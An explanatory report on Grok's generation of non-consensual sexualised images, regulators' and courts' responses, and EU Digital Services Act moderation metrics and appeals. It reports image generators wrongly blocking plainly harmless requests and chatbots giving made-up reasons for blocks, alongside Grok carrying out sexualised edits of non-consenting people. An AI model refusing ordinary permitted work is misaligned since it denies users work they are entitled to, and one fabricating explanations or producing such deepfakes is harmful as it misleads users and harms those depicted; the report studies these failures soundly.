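These results don't prove that X's announcement was false. Reuters found that the Grok account on X was no longer producing sexualised images on the same scale, which is what X had promised to stop. The reporters got their images from the chatbot, where different rules applied. They also couldn't test the geographical blocks properly, because X hadn't said where they applied. X's measures seem to have worked best on publicly visible images.

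Other checks in January had similar results. LBC reports that Guardian journalists gave Grok Imagine, xAI's image and video generator, photos of clothed women and asked for versions in bikinis. It went further, making short videos of the women undressing. AI Forensics found that an overwhelming majority of the user-made Grok content it analysed in mid-January showed nudity or sexual activity, according to Euronews (2026). The tool had a "spicy mode" for adult content, so some of this content may have been allowed, and the finding doesn't show that Grok granted most forbidden requests.

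The limits of the technology don't explain the failure, since OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama all refused to produce any images when Reuters gave them the same or nearly the same requests. In the Oversight Board's cases, Meta had trouble establishing whether the person in an image had consented, but the Reuters reporters told Grok outright that the person had not.

In June, five months after the public outcry, Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an elected American politician on Grok.com, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). Like the journalists' investigations of YouTube, Wired's search doesn't give an error rate, but the images were made with the company's own tool and hosted on its own website. Even if the checks on requests had improved by then, either the company hadn't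 removed older images or newer ones were still getting through.

### Regulators and the question of who is responsible

Britain's media regulator, Ofcom (2026), opened an investigation into X on 12 January. Three days later it called X's new measures "a welcome development" but kept the case open. According to Digital Policy Alert, Ofcom announced in February that its researchers would audit X and Grok during February and March, using accounts and devices that Ofcom controlled. The audit could provide better evidence than a handful of reporters' requests if Ofcom publishes the method and the counts.

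Ofcom had still reached no finding on the Grok images when it updated *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) on 14 October, and the update included no audit results. Ofcom had found that some accounts could see age-restricted pornography on X without proving that the user was an adult. X then fixed this problem, which Ofcom said was not directly connected to the reports about Grok. Ofcom narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content and promised another update before the end of the year.

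British law treats the host and the generator differently. In February, Ofcom (2026) explained the limits of the Online Safety Act for AI chatbots and determined that xAI fell outside its investigation, according to Digital Policy Alert. Ofcom can therefore examine whether X did enough to keep an image off its platform, but in this case it can't hold xAI responsible for making the image. The law may treat the tool and the platform as separate businesses, even though the company's technical advantage comes from combining them.

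A similar question arises in the European Union, where the European Commission opened its own investigation on 26 January. Vergnolle found that X had published three annual reports on the risks of its service without assessing Grok in any of them. One report rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X should have included Grok because it is either part of X or closely enough related to it. The Commission had not decided the case by 3 December. An EU ban on AI tools for undressing people took effect that week.

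Vergnolle also points to the small size of Grok's safety team, which had two or three people for most of 2025, according to internal documents. Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users in the last quarter. A small team can set strict automatic rules, but it would struggle to test them, look at failures and respond to complaints.

The US states of Virginia and Oregon sued X and SpaceX over the images on 23 November, according to Barmann's *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images* (2026). SpaceX is a defendant because it now owns xAI. AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026) reports that the states' attorneys general argue Elon Musk's businesses avoided safeguards when they designed and launched Grok. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

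xAI, meanwhile, has tried to hold a user responsible. In July it sued a South Carolina man for allegedly using Grok to make child sexual abuse material, while it was itself facing lawsuits that blamed the company (Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, describes both sides). The user and the company can both be at fault. A clause that makes users responsible for their output doesn't explain why the generator carried out a request that its owner forbids.

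### When generators block harmless requests

ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama did much better than Grok in the Reuters test, but a tool that rejected every request to edit a photo would have done equally well. Testers could check whether a tool refuses too much by pairing each forbidden request with a similar harmless one, such as changing the colour of someone's coat, and counting the errors on both.

Gao and colleagues looked for such errors in users' reports. They collected 1,123 Reddit posts about moderation in six generative tools and analysed a random sample of 130, along with 3,839 comments. Users said that all six tools had blocked malicious requests. They also complained that every tool sometimes ignored the context of creative work, for example by treating violence in a fantasy story as a real threat. Users reported that five of the six had blocked plainly harmless requests.

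Single words seemed to trigger some blocks. One user couldn't ask for a "headshot", meaning a portrait, apparently because the word can also refer to a shooting. Other decisions were inconsistent. The filter blocked a request for Batman and Catwoman getting married but allowed the same request with two other DC Comics characters.

Like other collections of complaints, these posts don't show an error rate, especially since the researchers searched for words such as "censor", "ban" and "block". The counts of five or six tools also don't mean that those tools had equally serious problems, since far more people discussed ChatGPT than Perplexity.

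App reviews have a similar bias. In *Understanding the Challenges and Opportunities of Generative AI Apps* (2025), 55% of reviews that discussed content policies expressed dissatisfaction and 28% were positive. Unexpected blocks on harmless requests were the most common complaint.

Outsiders have particular trouble measuring wrongful blocks at the request stage. Other people may have seen or saved a post before it was wrongly removed, but a blocked request leaves no public trace unless the user writes about it. Before the 2024 US election, ChatGPT refused more than 250,000 requests for images related to the campaigns. OpenAI could use its records to count how many were attempts to deceive and how many were obvious jokes, but outsiders can't work out the proportions from the total.

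Users often couldn't find out why a tool had blocked them. Some asked the chatbot, which gave a made-up reason or replied that it didn't know. One person requested pencil sketches of foxes and found one of the four images censored, and ChatGPT couldn't explain why. A separate filter may have made the decision, in which case the chatbot had no access to the reason.

Appeals offered little help. Only five of the 14 tools in Gao and colleagues' policy study clearly described a way to appeal outside the courts, and most of those appeals covered account restrictions, not blocked requests or removed images. DreamStudio, an image generator, told users who were unhappy about a blurred picture to try a different prompt. That is a minor inconvenience for someone who wants one picture, but some tools count blocked requests as warnings. One user waited five months to recover an account that OpenAI had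 closed over image requests.

The complaints continued in 2026. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), which draws on social media commentary about AI harms, has separate categories for blocked harmless requests, wrongful account bans and the lack of a person to appeal to. OpenAI now accepts appeals by email or through its support service. It promises to reverse an action if an appeal succeeds, but says only that it "may" notify users of a decision and "may" reassess that decision. It gives no deadline and doesn't say whether a person will read the appeal.

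Social media platforms are no more specific about AI-made posts. In their study of 40 platforms' policies, Gao and colleagues found that only Reddit and X described appeals when discussing how they moderate AI-made content. Neither explained how it would handle these appeals differently from others. A company with its own generator could give the reviewer the original request, which might show that a user accused of making a sexual image had asked for something different.

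## What European law makes platforms disclose, and what appeals reveal

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires platforms in the European Union to give users a reason for each restriction, hear their complaints and let them seek an outside opinion. It also requires platforms to publish figures on the accuracy of their automated systems. These figures cover all content, and nobody can reliably tell which of it is AI-made.

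### From a removed clip to a published error rate

If a platform removes the hospital clip that a user in Spain posted, Article 17 requires it to send the user a statement of reasons. The statement must identify the rule or law at issue and disclose whether software found the clip or decided to remove it. The user then has at least six months to complain, free of charge. Under Article 20, the platform must decide the complaint under the supervision of qualified staff, and not solely by automated means. If the platform leaves the clip up, a viewer who reported it can complain in the same way.

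Article 21 lets either of them take the dispute to an outside body certified by a national regulator. The platform must engage with that body in good faith and pay the fees if it loses, but it doesn't have to follow the body's decision.

These rights apply only to restrictions, and an AI label that leaves a post's reach and income unchanged probably doesn't count as one. A photographer whose real picture gets a false AI label may therefore receive no statement of reasons, and the mistake may never appear in the official statistics.

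Article 24 makes platforms send their statements of reasons, without personal data, to a public database run by the European Commission. Article 15 requires regular reports with "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of automated moderation. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must report twice a year and break accuracy down by official language. Article 37 also makes them pay for a yearly independent audit.

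Article 15 doesn't define accuracy, and for two years each platform chose what to report. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) introduced common templates, which took effect on 1 July 2025.

### What the accuracy figures measure

Davy argues in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* that counts of removals and appeals can't show whether moderation is accurate, and that the absence of precision and recall is hard to justify. Most large platforms' new reports do include figures labelled precision and recall. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) compared these figures for eight platforms in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*.

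The table shows three of the eight for July to December 2025. The complaint totals come from monthly averages in *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed* (2026), an analysis by the Danish government's Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati. Facebook's automated share comes from Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) and covers the first half of 2025.

| | Facebook | TikTok | YouTube (excluding ads) |
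|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Restrictions on the platform's own initiative | 172 million | 259 million | 30 million |
| Share of removals decided by software | 81% | 93.8% | Report and database disagree |
| Accuracy | 100% | 91.8% | 98.9% |
| Precision | 96% | 97.6% | 86.4% |
| Recall | 52% | 93.8% | 0.15% |
| Complaints | 6.5 million | 15.1 million | 0.4 million |

According to Meta, Facebook's automated systems miss nearly half of all violations. Meta's better-known figure is consistent with this because it covers only the violations Meta caught, more than 90% of which it found before any user reported them.

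TikTok reports far higher recall, but it may have measured something else. According to Social Media Today, its automated systems acted on the same share of violating content, 93.8%, without human review. If TikTok used one number for both, its "recall" is the share of *known* violations that software handled, and it excludes violations that nobody found.

The three measures can also be checked against one another. If a platform calculated accuracy *A*, precision *q* and recall *r* on the same items, the share of those items that broke a rule must have been

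*p* = (1 − *A*) / (1 − 2*r* + *r*/*q*).

For YouTube, *p* is about 1.1%, which is plausible for ordinary traffic. But a million such items would include roughly 10,800 violations, and YouTube's systems would flag only 19 items and be right about 16 of them. YouTube surely catches more than that, so it probably calculated recall on some unusual basis. The systems' accuracy is still 98.9% because nearly all the items are permitted.

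For Facebook, *p* is at most about 1%, if Meta rounded its accuracy to the nearest whole per cent. For TikTok, *p* is about 96%, so a check that flagged everything in the set would have been about 96% accurate, compared with the 91.8% TikTok reported. Snapchat reported 84% accuracy, 94% precision and 95% recall, for which the formula gives an impossible *p* of 145%. Its figures must therefore come from different sets of items or from incompatible averages.

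The platforms' accuracy figures therefore aren't comparable. TikTok's 91.8% would describe a set made up almost entirely of violations, while YouTube's 98.9% would describe one with hardly any.

### Agreement with reviewers, or survival on appeal?

A platform can count a decision as correct if a trained reviewer agreed with it, or if it was never reversed. Before the common templates, Meta used the second method. Its "automation overturn rate", the share of all automated actions that it later reversed, was 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram together in the first half of 2025. Meta called the rate only an approximate indicator, since some restored posts did break a rule and some posts removed by mistake are never restored.

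Meta also gave the rate for Facebook posts in each of the EU's 24 official languages. It ranged from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese, with 10.7% in English and 23.1% in Italian. All 24 rates are higher than the overall 4.1%, probably because the overall rate includes accounts as well as posts. Meta's software closed 105 million Facebook accounts in those six months, nearly all under its "account integrity" rules, and few of the owners complained. Because closed accounts dominate the overall rate, it is of little use to someone whose Italian post was removed.

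For the next half-year, Meta reported 96% precision on Facebook, meaning 4% of automated actions were wrong. This is so close to the 4.1% overturn rate that Meta may again have counted only reversed decisions as mistakes. If reviewers had judged a random sample instead, the error rate would normally be higher than the overturn rate, because a sample also picks up mistakes that nobody appealed. Meta's worldwide precision for the third quarter of 2025, which does rest on reviewers' labels, was only "more than 90%" on Facebook. That figure also covers decisions by people and other regions, so it doesn't contradict the 96%, but using it instead could more than double the apparent error rate.

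TikTok's 97.6% precision is the share of automated decisions "confirmed as correct", in TikTok's words. The phrase could describe either method.

Platforms also had trouble with the breakdown by language. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead, and Pinterest gave no breakdown. A figure for Belgium mixes Dutch, French and German, so it can't show whether a system is worse in one of them.

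The reports for the first half of 2026 came out in August. Social Media Today reported that TikTok removed about 104 million items in the EU, 94.1% of them automatically, and that Meta's EU moderation staff fell from about 7,700 to 5,900 between its two reports. Meta was replacing reviewers with language models over the same months, so comparable error rates would be especially useful.

### What the public database contains

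The eight platforms sent the database 630 million statements of reasons in the second half of 2025. The European Commission's *Statement of reason details* shows an entry from 2026 about a text post uploaded on 18 May. The platform classed the post as illegal or harmful speech and acted on its own initiative, using automated means both to find it and to decide what to do. The entry doesn't include the post, because the database leaves out anything that could identify a user. Without the posts, outsiders can't judge whether any of these decisions was right.

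Even the counts are doubtful. The database and the platforms' reports should cover the same decisions, but Trujillo and colleagues found large gaps between the two in the number of restrictions that platforms imposed on their own initiative under their terms of service.

| Platform | In the platform's report | In the database |
|---|---:|---:|
| Facebook | 171.8 million | 183.9 million |
| TikTok | 258.7 million | 169.2 million |
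| YouTube (excluding ads) | 30.0 million | 0.17 million |
| X | 20.9 million | None |
| Snapchat | 19.8 million | 0.69 million |
| LinkedIn | 4.0 million | 0.15 million |

The law may explain part of this. Article 17 doesn't require platforms to send a statement of reasons when they act on deceptive high-volume commercial content. Most of LinkedIn's moderation is removing fake accounts, some of which may fall under this exemption. But the exemption can't explain why Snapchat recorded 1.76 million actions in the database after reports of illegal content, while its own report lists 2,961. Trujillo and colleagues suggest that separate teams using different definitions may supply the two sources. *From Reports to Reality*, a 2025 study of Instagram's compliance data, treats such inconsistencies as possible signs of misreporting or poor governance.

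Automation is just as hard to trace. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation but marked none of their database entries as fully automated. X reported making nearly all its decisions without automation and on the day the content appeared, which Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible.

The database has a category for AI-made content, "synthetic media", but platforms use it too inconsistently for it to be useful in measuring errors. X put the tag on almost all of its roughly 218,000 entries and classed only a few dozen as text, although X consists largely of text. TikTok never used the tag, although it has a policy on AI-generated content and has labelled billions of items.

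The reports don't fill this gap. Across the eight platforms, about 240 million decisions were filed under vague "other" categories, including 91% of Snapchat's decisions and 70% of Facebook's, according to the Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati. New reporting templates can also produce apparent trends. After Snapchat changed how it reported, the number of notices it recorded about sexual exploitation and abuse of minors dropped from 50,000 a month to about 100, which is not evidence that abuse fell.

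The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) takes a more favourable view. The Commission has a point, since Trujillo and colleagues could compare the files by computer only because the platforms had used common templates. The comparison revealed contradictions that earlier formats would have hidden.

### What auditors can add

Auditors have access that academics lack. They can ask YouTube for the counts behind a recall of 0.15%, or draw their own sample of TikTok's decisions and have people judge them. Zornetta (2026) therefore considers the Article 37 audits one of the Act's most significant answers to the old problem that nobody could verify platforms' reports, which critics dismissed as public relations.

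According to KPMG (2026), an accounting firm that compared the published audit reports, results are steadily improving, but content moderation and transparency reporting remain difficult, which fits the academic findings. Still, a good result doesn't show that a platform's moderation is accurate. The auditor gives an opinion on whether the platform met its legal duties, and a platform can meet the duty to report an error rate even if that rate is high. The platform also chooses and pays the auditor, though the Act bars fees that depend on the result and limits how long one firm can stay, as in financial auditing.

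### Why appeals miss most mistakes

Successful appeals are the most concrete evidence of error that platforms publish. According to the European Commission, users appealed 165 million decisions through the platforms' own appeals processes in the two years after the Digital Services Act began to apply, and the platforms reversed 30% of them. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) puts the total at nearly 50 million reversals. These reversals show that platforms make many mistakes, but they don't give an error rate for the decisions that nobody appealed.

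The million-post example shows how many mistaken removals appeals can miss. The check flagged 28,800 posts, of which 19,800 broke no rule. If the platform removes all the flagged posts, a tenth of the wronged users appeal, and every one of them wins, the platform reverses 1,980 removals. That is 6.9% of all removals, although 69% were mistakes.

In general, if only wronged users win,

share of removals reversed = share that were wrong × share of wronged users who appeal × share of those who win.

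A platform can lower its overturn rate, the share of removals it reverses on appeal, by making fewer mistakes, but also by hiding the appeal button or rejecting good appeals. If 69% of a platform's removals are wrong and 2% of the wronged users appeal successfully, it reverses 1.4% of its removals. If only 10% of another platform's removals are wrong but half of the wronged users appeal successfully, it reverses 5%. The second platform is more accurate and corrects a larger share of its mistakes, yet its overturn rate is more than three times as high.

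Facebook's report for the first half of 2025 shows how much appeal behaviour varies for users' posts in the EU, excluding ads and Marketplace listings.

| Rule | Posts removed | Removed by software | Complaints per 100 removals | Complaints that succeeded | Removals reversed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Adult nudity | 2.9 million | 94% | 13.7 | 55% | 7.6% |
| Fraud | 0.6 million | 54% | 23.8 | 54% | 12.8% |
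| Cybersecurity | 1.6 million | 91% | 2.6 | 94% | 2.5% |
| Hateful conduct | 0.9 million | 49% | 21.4 | 12% | 2.5% |
| Spam | 10.9 million | 99% | 3.6 | 27% | 1.0% |
| All rules | 23.8 million | 81% | 9.5 | 35% | 3.3% |

(Some complaints and reversals concern posts that Facebook removed in an earlier period.)

Facebook reversed 2.5% of its removals for cybersecurity and the same share of those for hateful conduct. But users won 94% of their appeals over cybersecurity and only 12% of those over hateful conduct. Hardly anyone appealed a cybersecurity removal. Many more such mistakes may have gone unchallenged, or the few users who appealed may have been the only ones with a case. Meta could find out at any time by reviewing a random sample of the removals nobody appealed.

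The median decision on a complaint to Facebook or Instagram took 0.9 hours. That speed doesn't prove that software decided alone, which Article 20 would forbid, because a large team working in shifts could match it. But the Act requires only that staff supervise the decisions, and the reports don't establish that a person reads each complaint. Users in Europe who lose accounts in bans like Meta's in 2026 therefore can't be sure from the reports that a person will read theirs.

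### Why outside disputes look so damning

The figures from outside bodies are much higher. User Rights, one of the certified bodies, found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of its concluded cases, according to the DSA Observatory's *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*. Appeals Centre Europe, which covers Meta's platforms, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, started with a grant from the trust that runs the Oversight Board, according to the Stanford Center for Internet and Society. Between April 2025 and March 2026 it received more than 24,000 disputes and could accept about half of them.

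Appeals Centre Europe asks the platform for the disputed content. If the platform doesn't send it within 30 days, the Centre may decide in the user's favour by default. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) separates these default decisions from the rest, so readers can calculate several overturn rates from the same cases. Each rate is a share of the Centre's decisions, not of all the platforms' decisions.

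| Decisions counted | Number | Against the platform |
|---|---:|---:|
| All, including defaults | 10,285 | 88% |
| Only those where the Centre saw the content | 2,907 | 59% |
| The same, without hate speech that platforms left up | 1,474 | 48% |
| Removed posts that the Centre saw | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Account suspensions where the Centre saw the content | Fewer than 150 | 35% |

The 88% mostly measures how often platforms failed to send the content. Such failures are serious because they deprive users of a review, but a default decision is made without reviewing the post. News of the Centre's first 1,500 rulings, with over three-quarters of platforms' decisions overturned, also combined default decisions with those based on a review.

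The 59% is based on judgments, but the cases are far from typical. Nearly half concern alleged hate speech that a platform had left up, and campaign groups submitted many of these after looking for clear violations. One group submitted hundreds of racist comments about football players after a Champions League match, and the Centre ruled against Meta in all 20 it had reviewed.

Individual users also choose whether to dispute a decision, so disputed removals may not be representative of all removals. Suppose a platform makes 100,000 removals and 9% are wrong. If 10% of the wronged users dispute the decision and 1% of the others do, the outside body receives 900 wrong removals and 910 correct ones. It would overturn about half of them, although the platform was right 91% of the time. An overturn rate of 52% for removed posts is therefore compatible with the precision that Meta reports, and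 also with a much lower one.

For account suspensions, platforms also affect the selection. The Centre accepted more than 5,000 of these disputes but received the content in fewer than 150. Meta sent it in fewer than 100 of over 4,600 cases. Platforms sometimes replied that they couldn't locate the content, and sometimes sent only the user's profile text. Without the content, they can't show that their checks were right. If they found strong evidence more easily than weak evidence, the 35% understates how often suspensions were wrong.

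One of the Centre's cases involved AI-made content, a TikTok video in which an artificial voice synchronised to a newsreader's lips described Russian missile launches against Ukraine. International Media Support, a media development organisation, disputed TikTok's decision to leave the video up. The Centre found that it used a trusted news source to mislead people about an important matter, which broke TikTok's policy on AI-generated content. The video was still online in mid-April 2026. The Centre's decisions took 65 days on average, so even a platform that followed every ruling would usually act long after most people had watched a news clip.

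The Centre doesn't accept disputes about impersonation. Someone whose face a stranger has copied with AI may have to bring the dispute under another rule, such as the one on harassment, or take it to a different body.

### What the Commission has done

On 24 October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram had broken the Act's rules on reporting illegal content and challenging decisions. Their appeal forms didn't appear to let users explain themselves or attach evidence, according to EU Reporter's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025). This can decide appeals about AI-made content, because without an explanation or new evidence the second reviewer sees only what the first one saw. A user whose real photo is removed as a fake needs to send the original file, and a satirist needs to explain the joke.

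The Commission also provisionally found that Meta and TikTok had made it too hard for researchers to get public data. A company can reply to preliminary findings or offer changes before any final decision. The Irish Times' *EU accuses Meta of failing to police illegal content online* (2025) noted that Meta could face a large fine, and that President Trump had threatened tariffs against countries that "discriminate" against American companies.

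During 2026 the Commission, national regulators, platforms and dispute bodies have been discussing best practices for outside disputes, including the missing content in suspension cases. The dispute bodies also want platforms to report whether they carry out decisions. Appeals Centre Europe had made more than 1,000 rulings on cases from three campaign groups, but knew of only a handful that platforms had implemented.

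### Cost, privacy and gaming

Platforms have reasons for disclosing less than critics want, some better than others. One is that measuring recall properly takes a lot of reviewing. If 1% of posts break a rule, reviewers must read about 10,000 random posts to find 100 violations, and the estimate would still have a margin of error of up to ten percentage points either way. Covering 24 languages would take 240,000 posts, or 800 weeks of work at 300 labels a week, roughly the pace Meta's researchers gave for expert reviewers. Smarter sampling would reduce the total, but small languages would still need a lot of labeling.

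Cost is a weaker excuse for handling appeals poorly. TikTok receives about 83,000 complaints a day in the EU. Having a person spend two minutes on each would take about 550 full-time staff, equal to 15% of the 3,738 moderators TikTok reports for the EU.

In response to the October findings, TikTok said that loosening its data safeguards would conflict with EU data protection law. That objection is reasonable when a researcher wants data about people who never agreed to share it, but much weaker when a suspended user asks an outside body to examine that user's own post. Google has also said that its user numbers may be too high because privacy protections limit tracking across devices. But Trujillo and colleagues point out that the reported numbers cover signed-in users, who should be easier to count.

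One worry about disclosure is that spammers will use it to learn how to evade the checks. The Act therefore lets the largest platforms remove confidential or security-sensitive passages from their public audit and risk reports, provided regulators get the full versions. This exception doesn't cover the accuracy indicators. A precision figure for Italian hate speech wouldn't help someone evade a check the way an exact threshold or a list of blocked terms would. Publishing recall is riskier, because offenders could learn from a very low figure which rule a platform barely enforces.

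Filing with Appeals Centre Europe is free for users, and groups can submit hundreds of cases at once, so platforms can also complain that the dispute system invites gaming. Bulk filing does distort the overturn rate, but a platform can answer the cases with little effort if it has kept the post and can name the rule it applied.
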